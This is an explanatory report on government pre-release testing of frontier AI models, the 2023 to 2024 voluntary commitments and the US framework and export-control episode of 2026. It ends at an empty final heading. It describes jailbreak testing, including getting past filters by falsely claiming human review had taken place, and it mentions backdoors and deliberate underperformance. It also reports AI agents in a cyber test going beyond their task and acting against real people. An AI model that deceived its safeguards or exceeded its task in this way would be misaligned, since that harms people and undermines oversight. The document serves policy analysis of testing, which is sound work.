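# Government testing of AI models before release: other countries' arrangements and the earlier voluntary agreements

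## What it means for a government to test a model before release

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines an AI model before its developer, the company that trained it, makes it generally available. Several governments now do this for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time or close to it. Developers of these models include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI has since been renamed, and its new name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises frontier models, and in China, the Cyberspace Administration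 runs a compulsory filing system for public AI services.

Testing of this kind aims to give governments a better understanding of the risks and to help developers secure their systems, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Both aims require developers to share something they would normally guard. They may agree to this because a technically skilled testing body can find real flaws, or skill may matter less than law, access to a market, or the wishes of the developer's home government. The British case offers some support for both explanations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, yet it has no legal power to compel access, and in autumn 2026 it lost its early access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold models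 back.

### One test, from notice to release

A test begins when the developer tells the testing body that a model is nearing release and the two agree on what the developer will hand over. This is usually a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, and it may differ from what customers get. It may come with or without its safeguards, the refusal training and filters that stop a model from giving harmful help. Testers use a version with safeguards to learn what a user could get out of the product, and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusal training, to learn what the model itself can do. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

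Testers normally reach the model through an interface to the developer's servers, so the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model and let whoever holds them run it) never leave the company. They can also work on the developer's premises, and the American agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Testers often have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

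Testers run different tests depending on what they want to learn. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, for example in cyber security or biology. A safeguard test looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to ignore its safety measures. Other tests check whether the model deceives its users or pursues goals nobody gave it.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a single test. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied helpful-only versions, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off individual defences so that AISI could test the others one at a time. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards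 in response to the attacks and AISI attacked again, with meetings roughly every week through the launches in July and August. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to retraining of the filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first.

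The developer hears the findings first. The UK government says AISI also shares its results with national security partners and foreign counterparts. In the United States, experts from across government can take part in CAISI's evaluations. The public sees less, though the two governments did publish an overview of their joint test of an OpenAI model, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. For the 2025 work, AISI published a short note and referred readers to the companies' websites for details, so most of what outsiders know about those tests comes from the companies themselves.

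Under the British and American agreements, the developer decides after testing whether to release the model. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and the UK government refers to helping companies make deployment decisions. The testers cannot make a company delay a release, though a worrying result may well persuade it to.

### What each level of access reveals and what it risks

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Charnock and colleagues use the term more loosely to include access to helpful-only versions and reasoning records, since the tester still only sends and reads text. That grouping hides the difference that matters most in dealings between governments and developers, so it is better to keep "black-box" for plain querying and call everything beyond it deeper access.

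The next level, grey-box access, gives testers partial access to the model's internals. They may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a black-box tester needs thousands of queries to measure that rate, while a tester with log-probabilities can estimate it from far fewer. Testers may also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), which can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (its internal state as it works) and its gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights). This gives them the best chance of catching a hidden backdoor or a model that underperforms on purpose. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box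 testing on a closed frontier model, so the evidence for it comes from work with models whose weights are public.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine the security risks developers take on when they give outsiders access to their models, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. With input from 39 experts, they built an Access–Risk Matrix that rates each combination of access type and security risk as low, medium or high. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. The table pairs their high ratings with what Charnock and colleagues say each kind of access lets a tester learn.

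| What the tester receives | What it can reveal | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Obvious dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Discovery of ways around the safeguards |
| Model internals, read only | Hidden abilities, backdoors, deliberate underperformance | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with the power to change them | Abilities that safety training had suppressed | Tampering, bypass of safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the test |
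| Training data | What the model may have learned | Reconstruction of the developer's methods, accidental exposure |
| The developer's own test results | Blind spots in its testing, support for its safety claims | Accidental exposure |

Access that lets testers change a model's internals is the most dangerous to grant. Querying the model and seeing the developer's test results carry the least risk overall, but a patient adversary can still use the model's answers to train an imitation of it. Sharing the weights is riskier because a copy cannot be recalled. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

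Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and they considered independent evaluators, not government regulators. Google supported the project. The technical routes to a leak are the same whoever the tester is, but the likelihood of a leak may well differ for a state body, and the matrix does not estimate that difference. The matrix also focuses on harm that people cause, by malice or by mistake, and largely omits the model's own misbehaviour. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone well beyond their task during a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most testing only after it had tightened internet controls and begun to monitor tests in real time.

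Both developers that have described deeper access at length think it helps testers find more vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave the two governments versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with the design of its filters and the scores the filters assigned. Testers could build an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each added defence. They found that they could get past the filters by falsely claiming that human review had already taken place, and one of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than just patch the flaw. Neither company compared its results with what the same testers would have found through black-box access, so the size of the gain is unknown, though it seems hard to doubt that there is one.

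### Four legal footings

A public promise is the weakest basis for testing. Anthropic, for instance, lists outside testing by AISI, CAISI and the evaluator METR on its page of voluntary commitments. A company that breaks such a promise damages its reputation if people find out.

A signed agreement settles in advance which models will be tested, when, and in what setting. It can allow very deep access, as in the 2025 tests, but it remains voluntary and its terms can change with politics. NIST says it renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan.

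A legal power to demand access to a model, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, means an authority doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill. The power helps only if the authority has staff who know what to ask for and how to use what they get, and a developer that complies grudgingly can still give much less than a willing one would.

When an authority merely has the right to ask, delay usually suits the developer, whose product may already be on sale. If completing the procedure is a condition of launch, as in the Chinese filing, delay costs the developer money, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. But this gives it a reason only to pass, not to help the tester find the model's worst flaws.

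These footings overlap in practice. A developer can sign the EU's code voluntarily while the AI Act binds it anyway.

### Why the date matters

Before release, a developer can still retrain a filter, hold back a feature or postpone the launch, and nobody outside has yet used the model for harm. Testers who start on release day get access at the same time as attackers. If they have only the public product, they also can't measure the model's abilities as well, because the product's safeguards hide what the model can do and its usage limits may prevent them from running enough trials.

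Testing a model after release is still useful. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities by attacking the released product. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, they let an attacker take over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It could do so because the flaws were in software, which can be patched. If a model gives real help with a weapon, the developer can tighten the model's filters or withdraw it, but cannot take back the help already given.

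Restricted release, in which only selected organisations get the model, falls in between. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, which want to assess a model; for independent evaluators; and for cyber defenders, who want to use it. A bank that uses a restricted model to find holes in its own network is not testing the model on the public's behalf. A government that tests at this stage can still influence a later general release, but not the safeguards that the first users received. This problem arose with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to selected US organisations in September 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* said that a later review could still uncover problems, but AISI would miss the period before launch when safeguards could change.

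Even testing a model before release may be late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

### An invented example: five days and thirty days

Suppose a developer gives a government body black-box access to its new model for five days, with the safeguards on. The testers set the model 60 hacking tasks. It solves 20, fails 25 and refuses 15. They also try to jailbreak it 300 times without success.

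The 20 solved tasks are solid evidence that the model can do at least that much. The 15 refusals don't measure its ability. The 25 failures may be due to the model's limits or the testers' lack of time, since in a few days they can run existing tests but hardly build new ones. The 300 failed jailbreaks are weaker evidence than they seem. If one attempt in a thousand would succeed, there is still about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that 300 independent attempts would all fail. A group of criminals making 5,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

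Now suppose the same testers have the model for thirty days, just over the 20 business days in the EU's code, with a helpful-only version, the safeguard designs and the monitors' reasoning. The helpful-only version solves 11 of the 15 tasks that the guarded one refused. The testers also write better tools for the model, and it solves 6 of the 25 tasks it had failed, which raises the total from 20 of 60 to 37. They have time for 3,000 jailbreak attempts, which cuts the chance of missing the one-in-a-thousand weakness to about 5%. In reality they would do better, because they can see which attempts come close.

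The longer test also has limits. Its results show what is possible with inside knowledge, which real attackers have less of. OpenAI noted that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to reach. The developer may also change the model partway through, so that some of the results describe a version nobody will use. Without white-box access, the testers would struggle to rule out a backdoor or deliberate underperformance. No test, however long, can prove that a dangerous ability is absent, though a competent search makes it less likely that one was missed.

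### Questions for every case

The arrangements differ so much in form that it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. Does the developer hand over the model because of a promise, an agreement, a legal power or a condition of launch?
2. Do the testers get it before general release, on the day, or after selected customers already have it, and for how long?
3. Do they only query it, or do they also get versions without safeguards, reasoning records, safeguard designs or weights?
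4. Are they looking for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards, misbehaviour by the model, or something else, such as forbidden political content?
5. Who sees the results, and who decides what the public may read?
6. If the results are bad, can anyone other than the developer delay, change or stop the release?

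## The first promises of early access, 2023 to 2024

Governments began with public promises, the weakest of these arrangements. Between July 2023 and May 2024, AI companies made three sets of promises, first to the White House and then at summits at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul. British ministers presented the Bletchley promise as an agreement to test new models before release. None of the three texts obliges a developer to hand a model to a government.

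### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Companies must red-team every major new model within scope, both internally and externally, for risks that include biological weapons, cyber attacks and self-replication. They are to draw on "independent domain experts", but they choose the experts themselves, so a company could hire a contractor, share nothing with any government, and still meet the commitment. The second commitment, on sharing information about risks,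 requires companies to set up or join a forum for this and to engage with governments "as appropriate".

The July commitments were also narrow in scope, covering only models more powerful overall than any already released, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. They did not require a company to red-team a new model that fell just short of a rival's best. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, so it also applied to developers behind the frontier.

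*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, pointed out at the time that the commitments didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules.

### The Bletchley statement

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2 November 2023), Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. A Reuters story, published in the Oman Observer as *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* (2023), likewise reported that leading developers had agreed to work with governments to test frontier models before release.

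The published text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a statement by the summit's chair. It lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. All of them "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The statement says models should be tested before and after deployment, but it does not use the word "access".

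It also gives the main role to the developer's home government. Governments are to ensure that outside evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", working with other governments as appropriate. For most of the companies present, the home government was the United States. Britain could claim that role for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. For the other companies, Britain could rely on a looser clause that preserves the right of countries where a model is in use to protect their own citizens.

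Six days later Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, described a stronger deal to MPs. According to the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said that nine companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one, had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks. When an MP asked whether they had agreed to full access, he said they had agreed to access "consistent with pre-deployment testing". He added that the agreement was non-binding and the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

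Clifford also said Britain wanted its testers to get each model in the form the public would get it: through a chatbot if the developer offered one, with fine-tuning if customers could fine-tune it, and in full if the developer planned to publish the weights. Britain was not asking for the weights of closed models. Three leading companies had agreed in the summer, before the summit, to give access, but the detailed contracts were still being negotiated because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security.

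The executives spoke more cautiously than the ministers. In the press release from the UK Government (2023), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see the institute launch, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither promised to give it a model. In the same release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability.

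In December 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether the government planned an AI bill. She said no, and cited the "landmark agreement" on testing among the things Britain had done instead. She defended waiting partly on the practical grounds that new models were due within six months, while a British law takes about a year to pass. Her point about speed was reasonable, but the agreement she relied on was a statement that nobody could enforce.

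### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The seven original White House signatories joined, along with Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. By February 2025 the UK Government had added more names to the list.

These commitments demanded more of the companies themselves than the earlier ones did. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below those thresholds.

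The wording on outside testing is weaker. When companies assess risks, they should consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by independent evaluators, their home governments or other bodies those governments approve. They must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by explaining that none do.

The Seoul text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the sixteen signatories has its headquarters in Britain, since Google signed rather than its London subsidiary. The text therefore gave AISI no claim of its own, even though the British government had co-hosted the summit. AISI could take part as an independent evaluator or with the approval of a developer's home government.

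The commitments also left companies to decide how much to tell governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) set out what fuller disclosure might include, such as which outside bodies would test a model, with what support and for how long.

| | White House, 2023 | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None, but companies were to start immediately | None | Safety framework due by the next summit, in France |
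| Depth and length of government access | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Publication | A report on each major new model, minus details too dangerous to disclose | Governments plan to share results with other countries where safe | Public information, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |
| Penalty for refusal | None | None | None |

### The dispute of spring 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the British institute test a model, Gemini, before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to share an unreleased model. Computer Weekly repeated the report in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* and asked the technology department whether voluntary promises were enough. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

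The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said more bluntly that the three companies had failed to share their models and that the commitments seemed to have fallen through. It gave the example of Claude 3, which it called the most powerful language model then available to the public. The Bletchley statement covered only "the next generation" of models and did not define the phrase, but it would be hard to argue that a new model at the top of the field fell outside it.

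UK AISI gave a more positive account in May 2024, saying it had tested one frontier model, which it did not name, before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley. This is consistent with Politico's report, since AISI would have tested one model if Google DeepMind had been the only company to cooperate.

In their report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that a lack of access to models, if true, would undermine AISI's mission. They asked the government which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. They also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and to give the developer's reasons. The report contains no explanation from the companies, and it refers to the Bletchley deal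 only as a "reported agreement".

A new government replied in January 2025, more than a year after Sunak's speech. According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker, it responded to each of the committee's 62 recommendations. The law firm Wiggin noted that the government was still working to secure access agreements with developers for testing before and after deployment.

By then access had improved. The British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December. Both tests followed agreements that the two companies signed with the American institute in August. So three of the four developers in Politico's story had shared at least one model with AISI by the end of 2024. The full list is still not public. When an MP asked in January 2026 about early access to models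 from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on any of these promises. It split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

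The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, though some may have had good security reasons to say little about it.

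The results on information sharing are the most relevant to government testing. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the American institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, for their August 2024 agreements. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the other companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium. Joining was therefore enough to meet the commitment formally, although a reader would probably take the commitment to mean sharing such information.

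Google got no point for sharing with government, although Politico had reported that Google DeepMind was the one developer to give AISI early access. Press reports did not count, so a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company. The average score for watermarking and related measures was high, at 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The scores also don't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, since companies may have red-teamed their models anyway.

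Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which relied on the companies' own answers. The magazine wrote to the seven original signatories in 2024, and all but Inflection replied. It found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing and public reporting. The two checks used different evidence but reached broadly similar results.

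For the Seoul commitments, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares companies' published policies and identifies what they have in common, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. The policies are statements of intent, so the comparison can show whether a company has a written plan for outside oversight but not whether it has followed the plan.

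### A useful start or unearned credit

The argument for vague promises is that they get companies to take part before anyone knows what a good test looks like. In November 2023 AISI was still building its methods, and a strict agreement might have locked in the wrong ones or driven companies away. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures leave room to try different approaches. Later events give this view some support. If Politico was right, OpenAI and Anthropic at first shared nothing before release, but they gave deep access for the 2025 tests. By July 2026, a minister had told Parliament that AISI was getting recent core frontier models before deployment from developers including Google DeepMind, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported.

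It is less clear that the promises caused the later cooperation. Three companies had agreed to give Britain access before Bletchley, and the joint tests came only after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with their own government. AISI had also spent the year hiring specialists, which gave companies a better reason to want its help. The statement may have eased the negotiations, but the cooperation could have happened without it.

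Wang and colleagues warn that such commitments can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing, which counts against the view that a public promise deserves credit when it is made, whatever happens next. Their warning fits the months after Bletchley well, except that ministers claimed more than the companies did. Sunak announced a landmark agreement, and Donelan cited it when asked about a bill. The published text contains no promise by Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI to give AISI their models, so they broke no published promise to do so. They may have broken a private understanding, if Clifford described it accurately. The companies did benefit from the headlines, and the statement set no penalty for refusing.

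More precise promises would have made the argument easier to settle. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, and suggest that companies report publicly, six months after signing, on what they have done. If the Bletchley promises had followed this advice, each developer would have reported in May 2024 which models it had shared and when. In the same month, MPs were asking the government for that list.

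## The United States: from two agreements in 2024 to the 2026 framework

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had accepted the White House commitments a year earlier, but those let them choose their own outside testers, while the new agreements named a government body. Less than two years later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model whose safeguards the government had helped to test.

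### Two memoranda

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release and work with the companies on methods of evaluating models and reducing their risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

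NIST announced few of the terms that would matter in a dispute. It did not say which models count as major, how many days testers get, whether they receive versions without safeguards, or what would happen if a company withheld a model. NIST said the agreements built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the companies' voluntary commitments, which a later president could abandon.

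### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes tested two models together that autumn. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their methods and findings in a technical report on 19 November, four weeks after the release. The US institute tested the model's safeguards and used another language model to grade the answers. Automated grading lets testers assess far more attacks than people could read, but the grades depend on the instructions given to the grader. The institute included those instructions in an appendix so that other researchers could check them.

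The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. This time the US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered three domains: biology, cyber security, and software and AI development. The last domain bears on whether a model could speed up the building of its successors. To test this, the UK AISI ran o1 as an agent, able to take a series of actions towards a goal instead of giving a single answer. The report also sets out what further work these agent tests needed.

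Both models are long out of date, but the reports are still useful as a measure of openness because each gives more than 30 pages of detail on a test done under a voluntary agreement.

### A new name and three more developers

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". In NIST's announcements, the stated purpose shifted from helping to advance "safe and trustworthy AI innovation" in 2024 to national security and a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition" by May 2026. By then CAISI had also become the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI.

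Much of the work continued. The body stayed inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and still described its work as measurement science. It kept its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic on renegotiated terms, and it still depended on companies agreeing to take part.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with announced agreements to five. The new agreements cover evaluation before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST said they were written to be flexible so that CAISI could respond quickly as AI advanced. Specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

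By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models not yet released. NIST did not break the figure down, so it is unclear how many took place before release or led a developer to change anything. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models.

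### The executive order of June 2026

Alarm about hacking led to the order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. A draft order from May would have given the government access to such models for up to 90 days before anyone else outside the company got them, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the version that President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days and adds a consulting role for the commerce secretary.

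Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The table compares the framework with CAISI's agreements.

| | CAISI's agreements | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Major new models", in the 2024 wording | "Covered frontier models", which the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates |
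| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Bodies in charge | CAISI, with help from other agencies | The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber security agency CISA, in consultation with Commerce and others |
| Main concern | Capabilities and safety risks in 2024, national security by 2026 | Advanced hacking ability |
| Results | Feedback to developers, with some public reports until June 2026 | Classified benchmarks, shared with developers "as appropriate" |
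| Penalty for refusing | None announced | None |

The 30 days end at the restricted release, not the public one. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks on 1 October and to the public in December, the government could have it from 1 September, three months before general release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before the banks got it would still meet the terms.

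The NSA decides which models are covered by measuring their hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave useful help with a biological weapon could therefore fall outside the framework, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements for early access to it. The order does not name CAISI, which can contribute its expertise only through the consultation with the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

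The framework also gives officials a part in commercial decisions, because developers would "collaborate" with the government to select the partners that get early access. The stated aim is to help defenders of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, fix their systems before attackers get similar tools.

Trump explicitly ruled out a licensing system. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But a later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the signing.

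### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cyber security programme.

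Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, the British AISI and several private organisations to attack Fable's safeguards before launch. They and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours on this, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

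Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

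The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

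Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its claims were specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict, and the government published no comparable technical evidence. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the withdrawal.

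They also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless and had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order. That scrutiny would have made it hard for the company to treat the order as optional.

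Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks working on a fix. The company trained a better classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

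When it announced the return, Anthropic offered designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also committed to assigning technical staff to work with the government's evaluators, providing a significant amount of computing power, and quickly notifying officials of serious jailbreaks. The company described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so not all of them resulted from the export controls.

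### An unusual use of export law

Export controls normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that a particular export needs a licence, and it has often done so for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* described this method as familiar but said the order was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

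*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepted that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern.

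The firm's other main doubt was whether remote use of a model counts as an export. A user who sends a question to Fable receives an answer, while the model stays on a server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

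The decision also involved less review than an ordinary export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was done elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Developers give CAISI models with their safeguards removed because they expect help in fixing flaws, and they may become more guarded if its findings can also support an order to withdraw a product.

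### Is it licensing?

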